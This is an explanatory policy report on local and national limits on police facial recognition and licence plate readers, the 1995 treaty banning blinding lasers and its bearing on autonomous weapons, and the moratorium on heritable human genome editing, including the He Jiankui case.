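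An oversight body can help by giving residents somewhere to object before a decision is final. Oakland has a standing privacy commission that reviews surveillance proposals in public. Milwaukee had no ban, but a Fire and Police Commission oversaw its police. More than 60 residents came to a commission meeting in February 2026, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). Commissioners learned at the meeting that the police had kept using facial recognition while a policy to limit it was still in draft.

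The department announced a voluntary moratorium within days. The commission and the city council were ready to step in if the police did not act (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The department could presumably lift the moratorium just as easily once that pressure fades.

Some cities lacked the authority to ban police use of facial recognition. In 2021 Baltimore's council restricted other uses but could not ban police use because the state of Maryland controlled the city's police department, SecurityInformed reports.

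### Why Congress has not passed a national ban

A national rule would address the biggest weakness of the city bans, which is that police can turn to an agency outside the city. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup in 2021 that a federal restriction or ban would be the best way to stop the use of facial recognition altogether. Members of Congress proposed one in June 2020, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, but neither house has passed it.

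The bill would stop federal agencies from using the technology. Despite its name, the first version had no time limit (Common Dreams, *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition*, 2020).

The bill uses federal grants to influence state and local police because the Constitution limits Congress's power to give orders to state governments but allows it to attach conditions to grants. Under the 2020 version, state and local police could receive Byrne grants, a major source of federal money for law enforcement, only if they adopted a similar ban. This condition could spread bans to places that would not otherwise pass them, but a police department that valued facial recognition more than the grant could turn down the money and keep the software.

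Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2021 and, according to *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023), again in March 2023. They did so again on 25 September 2026, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). The new version would again deny federal grants to states and local governments that do not adopt a matching ban. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

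One obstacle is that the bill lacks bipartisan support. The sponsors named in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2026 were all Democrats, except Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them. They also rely heavily on the 2019 federal study of racial disparities, in which some software produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The software has improved since that study, which was almost seven years old when the latest bill was introduced.

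The federal government would also have to give up a tool it increasingly uses. Mills reports that Customs and Border Protection is extending facial recognition in 2026 to all non-US citizens travelling through air, land and sea ports of entry. In February 2026, some of the same sponsors proposed a narrower bill covering only that agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), the bill would also require deleting data already collected and let individuals and state attorneys general sue.

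Bans had also made little progress in the states, and some states set conditions on police use instead. SDM's *Items Tagged with 'facial recognition ban'* cites a Security Industry Association analysis that found that bans and severe restrictions had failed in at least 17 state legislatures in 2020 and 2021. The association's members sell the technology, but the laws it describes support its account. Maine's legislature considered a broad ban on government use, then passed a law allowing police use under narrow conditions. The Security Industry Association's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that both Utah's public safety department and the ACLU backed that state's rules. If Congress made grants conditional on a matching state ban, a state like Utah could lose them despite having detailed rules of its own. That gives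 Utah's representatives a reason to oppose the bill even if they share some of the sponsors' concerns.

### The revolt against licence plate readers

Local opposition to police surveillance revived in 2026, but it mainly targeted automated licence plate readers rather than facial recognition. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and record each plate with the time and place, so police can search for where a car has been. Many cities rent them from a company called Flock Safety. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) cites a count by Secure Justice, the group suing San Francisco, of more than 90 cities and counties that ended Flock contracts in August alone. That is about four times as many places as have ever banned facial recognition.

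The opposition also crosses party lines. Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways days after the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked them as a threat to privacy. In Texas, another Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras by 54 percent to 46, according to Crow's Nest's *Edgewood votes to remove Flock devices* (2026).

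Reports of police abuse have driven much of this. In Lufkin, Texas, one officer was indicted on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data. Drivers can object to an officer looking up where they have been without understanding how the software works.

San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its Flock contract and withdraw the police department's permission to use plate readers. Three members who had supported the cameras in 2025 changed sides, two of them after learning that police had used the system to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police said investigating alleged misconduct was an authorised use. Mayor Todd Gloria had said he would not veto the decision.

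NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that a city ordinance requires the council to review surveillance technologies every year, and that the council moved the Flock review up from December because of the scandal. Opponents could therefore challenge the contract without waiting for it to expire or drafting a new law.

New Bedford, Massachusetts, went further and passed an ordinance banning city use of the cameras. Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed it, and on 25 November the council overrode him by eight votes to three, the minimum for the required two-thirds majority. The ban had little immediate effect because the cameras had been off since August and the contract had ended two weeks before the override, as The Providence Focal's *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reports. But the city now cannot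 sign a new contract without first changing the law.

On 3 December, the city council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted to stop police from using Flock cameras. As of 5 December, Mayor Brett Smiley had promised a veto, but the outcome was still undecided. The vote was nine to three, which leaves supporters one vote short of the ten they need to override him (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras*, 2026).

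These decisions show that local politics can still restrain police surveillance, and that the coalition behind them can be broader than the one behind the facial recognition bans. They are weaker evidence that cities want less surveillance overall. Most of the places in Secure Justice's count ended a contract with one company and can still hire another. For example, the council in Syracuse, New York, dropped Flock in March 2026 after reports that police had inadvertently opened local drivers' data to a national network that included US Customs and Border Protection. The city moved to another vendor's plate readers, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Syracuse, NY Common Council Revokes Flock Safety License Plate Reader Contract*.

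A city can close that route, as Tempe, Arizona, did. Tempe switched off its 33 Flock cameras in August and said it would not replace them, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). In October it banned city agencies from using plate readers made by any company. Even a rule that broad does not cover other surveillance devices. San Diego's council, for example, renewed permission for dozens of other police surveillance technologies on the same night it rejected plate readers.

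The council also voted five to two that night to withdraw permission for the city's Smart Streetlights, which carry cameras. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts that San Diego agreed about a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras, and that public opposition ended the programme. Streetlight cameras later returned, and the council had to vote on them again.

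## Did the treaty against blinding lasers keep the weapon off the battlefield?

Blinding lasers never became a standard weapon, but the treaty is only part of the reason. On 5 October 1995, the day delegates in Vienna settled the treaty's wording, the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been about to manufacture. Few armies seem to have wanted such weapons badly after that, and the treaty still allowed them to use lasers that dazzle people, guide bombs or burn drones.

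### From science fiction to a treaty

The effort began at a Red Cross conference in 1986, where Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected. According to Doswald-Beck, most of the others knew nothing about them and thought they were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations several times over the next two years, without success. A 1988 US Army legal memorandum, republished by the ICRC, cited Sweden's failures as evidence that states did not want a ban.

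The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to collect evidence on whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in large numbers, what a beam does to an eye, and how blindness compares with other war wounds. It wanted that comparison because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier would rather be blind than dead. (Human Rights Watch later replied that this was a false choice, since an enemy who has blinded a soldier will probably shoot him next.) Thirty-seven government officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but most favoured adding a protocol to the 1980 convention on inhumane weapons.

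A conference to review that convention gave the campaign its chance. France had asked for the conference because of landmines, and Sweden had to press hard before other governments agreed to put new weapons on its agenda. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the US delegation opposed having one.

The United States changed its position within eight months. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published the first public account of ten American laser weapon programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to ask the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 1 September, Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would back a treaty against them. The conference opened three weeks later and adopted the protocol on 13 October, although its talks on landmines broke down.

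The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to accept it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 parties as of March 2025, while the Dutch government's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* lists 110 and the UN treaty record lists 109. China joined in 1998 and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not join until January 2009. According to UNODA, North Korea and Iran remain outside the parent convention.

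### What the four articles require

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Delegates disagreed about the word "specifically", because several weapons then in development could attack both eyes and optical instruments. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The US delegation said it covered weapons for which blinding was only one purpose, and the ICRC urged delegates to write that reading into the text. They did, so the ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several.

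Austria proposed the same article's ban on transfers, arguing that a party might otherwise pass the weapon to a government outside the treaty, which could then use it.

Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training their troops, to avoid permanently blinding people with any military laser. An earlier draft would have forbidden anyone to use a laser against people's eyes as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could then face war crimes charges. Germany's delegates answered that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The compromise placed the duty on states. When the United States joined, it added that anyone judging a commander's decision must go by the information reasonably available at the time.

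Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. A laser that burns out a camera need not hurt the person watching the screen, but one aimed at a pair of binoculars leaves them intact and blinds whoever is looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and direct, so Article 3 cannot excuse it. Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* takes the opposite view, because the treaty protects only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The wording gives Vice's reading some support, since a weapon designed solely to blind people through binoculars would seem to escape Article 1, even if it could also blind a bystander's naked eye at closer range.

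Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, which it sets at sight worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must be within 20 feet of something to see what normal eyes can make out from 200. Professor Marshall, a specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, warned delegates that this was the wrong test because it measures blur, which suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway so that they could tell whether someone had violated the treaty, and one added that its weapons designers needed a number too. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier who loses all sight in one eye falls outside the definition if the other still sees well.

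The protocol leaves states free to develop and stockpile blinding lasers. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, it also doesn't require them to disclose existing stocks, and it provides for no inspections and no sanctions for a breach. Austria proposed a mild clause requiring parties to consult one another about problems, and India strongly supported it, but the delegates ran out of time. As a result, a government that suspects another of cheating has no procedure to follow under the protocol.

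The delegates left production and compliance to later review conferences. The convention's parties scheduled the seventh for 16–20 November 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025), they had trouble finding a delegation willing to chair it, after meetings at which some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate.

### Why the ban turns on design

The ICRC had proposed a simpler rule that would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several countries were unwilling to ban blinding without naming a weapon, and others worried about how the rule would affect their ordinary lasers.

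A laser beam widens as it travels. Once it has spread well beyond its original width, its radius grows in proportion to distance, so the same light covers an area that grows with the square of distance. For a laser of power P whose beam spreads at a small angle θ on either side of its centre line, the intensity at distance r is roughly P / (πθ²r²). Someone 50 metres away therefore receives (300/50)² = 36 times as much light per unit area as someone 300 metres away from the same laser.

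A laser beam weakens as it spreads, so a device that safely dazzles a driver at 300 metres may injure a pedestrian at 50. *Flash -- Sizzle -- Dark Spot* (Wood, 2012), an article for the US Army's safety centre, gives the effective range of the Army's green dazzlers as 20 to 300 metres. The beam is about 225 times as intense at 20 metres as at 300. This is a rough estimate, because air absorbs some of the light and the beam has barely spread when it is very close to the device.

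A laser pulse that dazzles one soldier can maim another who is standing closer. One example is China's ZM-87, a portable laser that the arms company Norinco was advertising in 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) quotes Norinco's specifications, which claimed that the device could injure a naked eye at two to three kilometres and cause temporary flash blindness at up to ten. Doswald-Beck says that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. That is probably untrue of a very weak laser, but a military dazzler has to be bright enough to stop a driver a long way off.

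Lasers not designed as weapons can also blind people. Human Rights Watch describes a 19-year-old German civilian who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away when he saw a bright red flash from it and immediately lost some sight in both eyes. A treaty against every laser that can do this would have covered rangefinders and target markers, which armies would not have given up. Human Rights Watch did not want them to, because these devices help troops hit military targets instead of the people nearby.

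The drafters' solution kept those lasers legal, but it made violations hard to prove, because two devices with identical beams can differ in legal status depending on what their makers intended. Norinco left unusually clear evidence of intent by advertising in a sales leaflet that its laser would injure enemy soldiers' eyes. Another company could describe the same device as a countermeasure against cameras.

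### What became of the weapons

The US Army described its own rifle-mounted laser this way. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. It had sent two vehicle-mounted systems called Stingray to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. The Laser Countermeasure System, the rifle-mounted device that Congress and campaigners were arguing about, was closer to being fielded. Peters (1996) reports in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that on 31 August 1995, the day before Perry's announcement, the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 working units and 25 low-power training units. It planned to buy about 2,500 in all, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

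Human Rights Watch reasonably suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect this programme, because the Army maintained that the laser was for disabling optical equipment. The suspicion proved wrong when the deputy defence secretary cancelled the programme five weeks later. A spokesman said Perry wanted the United States to lead by "swearing off" lasers intended to blind people. The cancellation went further than the treaty, which does not ban production and arguably permits lasers aimed at optics.

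Some of the Army's lawyers still argued, in a memorandum of 1 November 1995, that the parties had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected that reading in a letter to a member of Congress the following May. The protocol had created no body to settle such questions, so correcting the lawyers' reading depended on legislators who kept asking and a defence secretary who agreed with them.

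American research into eye damage also continued. Vice quotes Dan Drollette, a former editor at a laser magazine, recalling that Air Force researchers told him and his colleagues in 2000 that they were studying which laser settings would most damage the cornea. The researchers said their aim was to protect American soldiers. The treaty would have allowed this work whatever its aim.

The evidence on China is less clear. In 1996, Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had taken the ZM-87 off the market. But UPI (2003) reported that laser detectors aboard two American Apache helicopters near the border between North and South Korea had picked up a beam, and that unnamed US intelligence officials suspected it came from a ZM-87 held by North Korea. Neither pilot was hurt, and an Army spokesman said that such detections happened occasionally along the border. If the officials were right, a ZM-87 had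 reached North Korea, but it is not clear that anyone broke the treaty. North Korea never joined, and the transfer ban did not bind China until May 1999, so an earlier sale would have been legal.

China has since built other portable lasers. RSIS (2018), a research school in Singapore, lists five kinds of Chinese laser gun that dazzle soldiers or their optical devices, and describes two of them, the PY131A and the PY132A, as blinding weapons. A product description does not show whether the designers meant the blindness to be permanent. Even if they did, the protocol allows China to make and keep these guns as long as it does not use them in war or transfer them to anyone else.

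The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. She writes that no party has violated it and that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published the same month, stated that nobody had even produced the weapons. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ZM-87 or with the American prototypes that the organisation had itself uncovered. Because there are no inspections, both statements can mean only that no violation had become public by 2015.

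Armies may have used blinding lasers in battle before the treaty banned them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Iraqi lasers injured more than 4,000 Iranian soldiers in the war of the 1980s, and a US military intelligence centre considered it "highly probable" that laser eye injuries had occurred in that war. Some of the injuries may have come from rangefinders. Still, these reports cast doubt on Doswald-Beck's description of the protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. Peters's claim that the ban came before "widescale deployment" is safer.

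The lasers that armies are now deploying mostly serve purposes other than blinding people. Funk and Toropin (2026), in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*, report that the American military brought down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, after misidentifying it. According to Janes, Britain awarded a £316 million contract in November 2025 for DragonFire, a ship-mounted laser. Norinco now markets a laser of similar power, about 50 kilowatts. The protocol permits all of these lasers, but beams this strong can endanger the eyes of anyone nearby, and the duty of precaution in Article 2 applies to them.

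### Dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States began sending dazzlers to checkpoints in Iraq in 2006. American soldiers were firing at or near approaching vehicles about eight times a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Safer Weapon, With Risks*. The dazzlers' bright green light let them warn drivers before shooting. A military eye doctor later said the dazzle should last about 15 minutes.

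Some of the lasers did lasting harm, at least to soldiers on the side using them. Stars and Stripes' *Military sees rise in eye injuries from lasers* (2009) reports that one Army command in Iraq recorded 64 laser incidents in about seven months from November 2008. The incidents injured 45 soldiers, two of them permanently. One had shone his laser through a bulletproof window to avoid exposing his arms, and the glass reflected the beam into his eye. The other was guarding a gate when a laser from an arriving convoy hit him. One of the men was left legally blind in one eye, which does not by itself meet the treaty's definition of blindness.

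Nobody seems to have counted injured Iraqis. A US spokesman said the military knew of none, but neither hospitals in Baghdad nor human rights campaigners had reliable figures. This gap is serious because soldiers carried dazzlers to point them at Iraqi drivers. Even the Army's count of its own injured was incomplete. Wood reports that the Army's safety centre received only 16 accident reports of laser eye injuries for fiscal years 2009 and 2010, which include the seven months in which a single command documented 45 injuries. One report may cover several soldiers, but commanders probably never reported many of the milder cases.

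These accidents did not violate Article 1, since the makers designed the lasers to dazzle. They raise the question of whether the United States took all feasible precautions under Article 2, which became binding on it in July 2009. Commanders tightened their training rules and confiscated unapproved lasers after the injuries had begun. That summer the Marines introduced a dazzler that cuts its power or switches off when someone comes within 65 metres. By the inverse-square rule, a person at 65 metres receives about 21 times the intensity at 300, so the cut-off prevents the most dangerous exposures and leaves the device usable at long range. This feature would have been feasible earlier if anyone had insisted on it.

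Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch worried that soldiers could use a weapon labelled as a dazzler to blind people on purpose, and that dazzlers would spread and undermine the ban. The protocol only partly protects against deliberate blinding. A commander who ordered troops to hold a dazzler to prisoners' eyes would breach the state's duty of precaution, but a soldier who did it on his own initiative might not breach the protocol. China's delegates had raised the case of a soldier acting without orders in Vienna, when they objected to a German draft that covered only orders.

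### Why armies have done without them

Law and stigma explain what happened in 1995 better than what has happened since. The Army had the money, a signed contract and a plan to buy thousands of rifle-mounted lasers. The Pentagon cancelled the program during the treaty negotiations, after a public campaign, and gave the coming ban as its reason. The treaty did not bind the United States for another 14 years, so political embarrassment mattered more than legal obligation. Human Rights Watch suggests that the same stigma has restrained states outside the treaty. That is possible, but nobody has shown that any of those states wanted the weapon and gave it up.

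Blinding lasers were also not very useful. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the American programmes and concluded that long-range guided weapons already did most of what the lasers offered. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator can't easily tell whether the beam has hit anything. To disable a sniper's scope, the laser apparently has to lie exactly on the scope's axis. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had a reason to play down the weapon's value, but Perry reportedly found little enthusiasm among senior officers either. Some soldiers evidently did want one, though, as the Marine Corps ranked a laser of this type fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat.

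Ordinary weapons were the main substitute for blinding lasers. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him, and the law allows it. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the legal website Just Security, calls it an anomaly that the law bans lasers that blind people but allows lasers that incinerate them. An earlier Just Security post says that advances in medicine may overturn the assumption that blindness is incurable. The treaty partly allows for this by covering only vision loss that nobody can reverse or correct. The anomaly remains, and it helps explain why the ban was easy to accept, since the ban took away very little that an army could not achieve by killing.

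Dazzlers came too late to explain the decisions of 1995. The Air Force had tried a laser illuminator during the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia, but a US official told the Los Angeles Times that the 2006 deployment was the first real use of devices meant to overwhelm people's sight. Dazzlers may, however, explain why the ban later came under so little pressure, since soldiers in Iraq who needed an option between shouting and shooting could use them without any change to the treaty.

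Rich armies also had a selfish reason to support the ban. Their troops depended heavily on binoculars and magnifying sights, which make a laser more dangerous to the eye. The ICRC predicted that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than a rifle, and its experts estimated that advanced countries would keep a monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. The threat was not immediate, because the American rifle-mounted laser cost far more than a rifle. But the Marine Corps was already warning that its men risked permanent blindness if they looked towards an enemy through binoculars.

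The evidence suggests that the campaign for the ban stopped at least one real weapon, and perhaps a second if Norinco's withdrawal was genuine. The case for crediting the treaty with three decades of restraint is much weaker, because armies had cheaper and more reliable ways to fight.

### Is it a precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners have often cited the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They argue that these weapons are abhorrent, as blinding lasers were, and that states can forbid them before they spread, as they did with lasers in 1995. Human Rights Watch made this argument to the convention's parties in November 2015, and Crootof replied within weeks.

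Crootof agrees that the laser ban worked but argues that it worked for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons. States knew what they were giving up, because the effects of a blinding laser were limited and predictable. They could keep their other lasers, and dazzlers or ordinary weapons could do the same military job. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any person and operate where no person would survive, so an army that renounced them would lose something it could not replace. Some armies already use weapons with a degree of autonomy, and governments disagree on where ordinary automation ends and the objectionable kind begins. An inspector would also struggle to tell whether a human or a program had chosen a target. Crootof compares the two weapons against a list of conditions that have favoured past bans and finds that only public campaigning clearly helps the case against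 autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch had already conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it argued that the greater danger makes a ban more urgent. Crootof answers that urgency does not make states willing to accept a ban. She is right, because a weapon's power to transform war would tempt a government to keep it.

A better reply is that several of the conditions Crootof treats as advantages of the laser ban did not exist until campaigners and diplomats created them. The line between a blinding laser and a permitted one was unclear when France, Britain and the United States were arguing over the word "specifically", and an Army lawyer was still disputing it after the conference had ended. Most governments had been indifferent for years, and the most powerful one opposed any protocol until three weeks before the talks began.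 Nobody could readily detect violations either, because the treaty had no means of looking for them. An unclear definition and a reluctant superpower in 2015 were therefore weak evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail.

That reply does not address Crootof's point about military value. Negotiators could improve the wording of the laser ban and campaigners could change Perry's mind, but neither had to persuade an army to give up a weapon it expected to depend on. Crootof recommends a convention that would regulate autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation, because states will sometimes accept limits on a weapon they refuse to ban.

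## Has the moratorium on heritable genome editing held?

The moratorium has held so far, with one known exception. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used edited embryos to start pregnancies that produced three children in 2018 and 2019, and a court sent him to prison. No other such births are known. The rules are only part of the reason, because editing an embryo reliably is still very hard and few couples have a medical need for it. Several American companies tried to commercialise the technique in 2025, but two of them closed because of money problems and internal conflict before any regulator had to stop them.

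### The rules that make up the moratorium

People use the word "moratorium" for a collection of national laws, a European treaty, statements by scientific summits and a clause in the US budget, rather than for a declaration by a single authority.

National laws are the strongest part of the moratorium because they can carry prison terms. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of those 96, 75 prohibit using a genetically modified embryo to start a pregnancy, although five of the 75 (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) allow exceptions. The other 21 have unclear rules or don't address the practice. None of the 96 explicitly permits it.

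Governments are much less strict about editing embryos that are used only in laboratory research. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group whose staff worked on the survey, reports in its summary, *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, that 23 countries prohibit such research, four of them with exceptions. Eleven explicitly permit it, six have indeterminate policies and 56 have no policy. In many countries, a company can therefore legally develop the technique up to the point of placing an embryo in a womb.

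The figure of 75 counts written prohibitions, and the survey included guidelines and codes as well as statutes. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) point out in *Response to Levrier* that they did not speculate about how courts might decide future cases. An older survey of 39 countries, summarised in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, found that 25 banned the practice by legislation, while China, India, Ireland and Japan relied on guidelines, which are easier to amend and harder to enforce.

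Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 survey on the same scale. The rules in at least one country have since become less clear. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing research, although an older statute appears to prohibit such research.

The Council of Europe opened the Oviedo Convention for signature in 1997. The treaty allows doctors and researchers to alter a person's genome only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants, and it leaves penalties to each state. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) notes that most European Union countries have ratified it. Germany and Britain have not, but both prohibit heritable editing under their own laws.

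International summits of scientists issued statements in 2015, 2018 and 2023, which universities, journals and funders pay attention to. All three concluded that it was too early to try editing in human pregnancies, but they differed on what should come next. The 2015 organisers set conditions for going ahead. The 2018 organisers thought it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). The 2023 organisers went back to listing what was missing, including evidence of safety and a finished public debate.

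The World Health Organization published its own framework for governing the technology in 2021 and recommended reviewing progress after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* reports that no review had appeared by the end of 2025 and calls the global system fragmented and largely voluntary.

Patent licences add a private restriction on heritable editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses several versions of CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool, including newer ones that cause fewer errors. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the institute's written licences forbid any use to modify the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). Non-profit institutions don't need a written licence for internal research, so the restriction falls mainly on companies.

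### How the US budget clause works

No US statute makes it a crime to edit an embryo and start a pregnancy with it. Congress instead adds a clause of about 100 words to the annual act that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. Robert Aderholt, a Republican representative from Alabama, introduced the clause, and Congress first enacted it in December 2015, about two weeks after the first summit.

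The clause relies on the ordinary procedure for testing new medicines. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA for an investigational-use exemption. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects.

The first part of the clause forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application for research that involves intentionally giving an embryo a heritable genetic modification. With this part alone, the agency would have had to stay silent for 30 days, after which the trial could have started. The second part prevents this. In the version that the U.S. Congress (2026) last enacted, such an application is "deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin. The clause also bars the exemption from taking effect. A company that went ahead anyway would be testing an unapproved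 product on people without an exemption, which drug law already forbids.

The clause doesn't affect laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy, because such work needs no exemption. The clause also has little force abroad. In 2015 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang used a related technique, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) with a donor's. The FDA treats this as a heritable modification. Zhang's team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, and she gave birth to a boy in 2016. The FDA told Zhang in a 2017 letter to stop marketing the procedure.

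The clause needs renewal every year because it restricts only the money in one year's budget. The latest version is in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. On 4 June, the House of Representatives passed a bill for the next fiscal year that contains the same clause (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Congress had not completed that bill by September, so it passed a stopgap act to fund the government through 11 December (*House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). The president signed it on 2 September (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026). Stopgap acts normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the clause is presumably still in force on 5 December 2026.

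If Congress dropped the clause, a licensing scheme would replace the ban. A company would have to apply to the FDA before attempting a gene-edited pregnancy, and the agency could refuse on safety grounds.

The budget clause expires every year, but it has been renewed for more than a decade because it belongs to a bill that Congress has to pass in some form, and each year's bill starts from the previous year's text. The clause stays in unless somebody takes it out, whereas California's moratorium on face-scanning body cameras lapsed on its expiry date. A House subcommittee tried to remove the clause in 2019, and the full committee restored it within two weeks.

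Few politicians want to be known for legalising gene-edited babies. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the rules could change because the Trump administration dislikes regulation and supports fertility treatment. So far the administration's allies in Congress have favoured keeping the clause. The Congressional Western Caucus' *FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies*, a Republican summary of the House bill, lists keeping it among the ways the bill supports the president.

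### What He Jiankui did

In 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in the hope that the children would resist infection.

The experiment met neither of the conditions set at the 2015 summit, which were that safety questions be settled and that there be broad public agreement. The medical case was also weak, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation.

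Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. The editing had changed both copies of the CCR5 gene in one twin but only one copy in the other, who probably gained little protection against HIV. Neither girl received the natural CCR5 variant that protects some people. The news broke in late November, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui defended the experiment. A third edited child was born to another couple the following year.

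He Jiankui had hidden the work from Chinese regulators. The court that later convicted him found that his team had forged an ethics approval. It also found that the team had arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

Several scientists abroad knew at least part of He Jiankui's plan. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of a pregnancy from an email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University said afterwards that he had tried to talk He Jiankui out of the project. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser, had worked with him, though Deem's lawyers denied that Deem had done research on human subjects. None of these scientists alerted the public, and none is known to have alerted the Chinese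 authorities. No organisation had told scientists where to report a colleague who was breaching the summit statement. The World Health Organization's 2021 framework recommended creating a confidential way to report such cases.

China had a rule against the experiment. In 2003 its health ministry issued technical standards for fertility clinics that forbade altering the genes of embryos for reproduction. But the standards were administrative guidelines without serious penalties, so prosecutors used a different law. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society calls the offence broad and China's gene-editing rules at the time ill defined. The offence applies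 to people who practise medicine without a licence, as He Jiankui did, so a licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might have escaped the charge.

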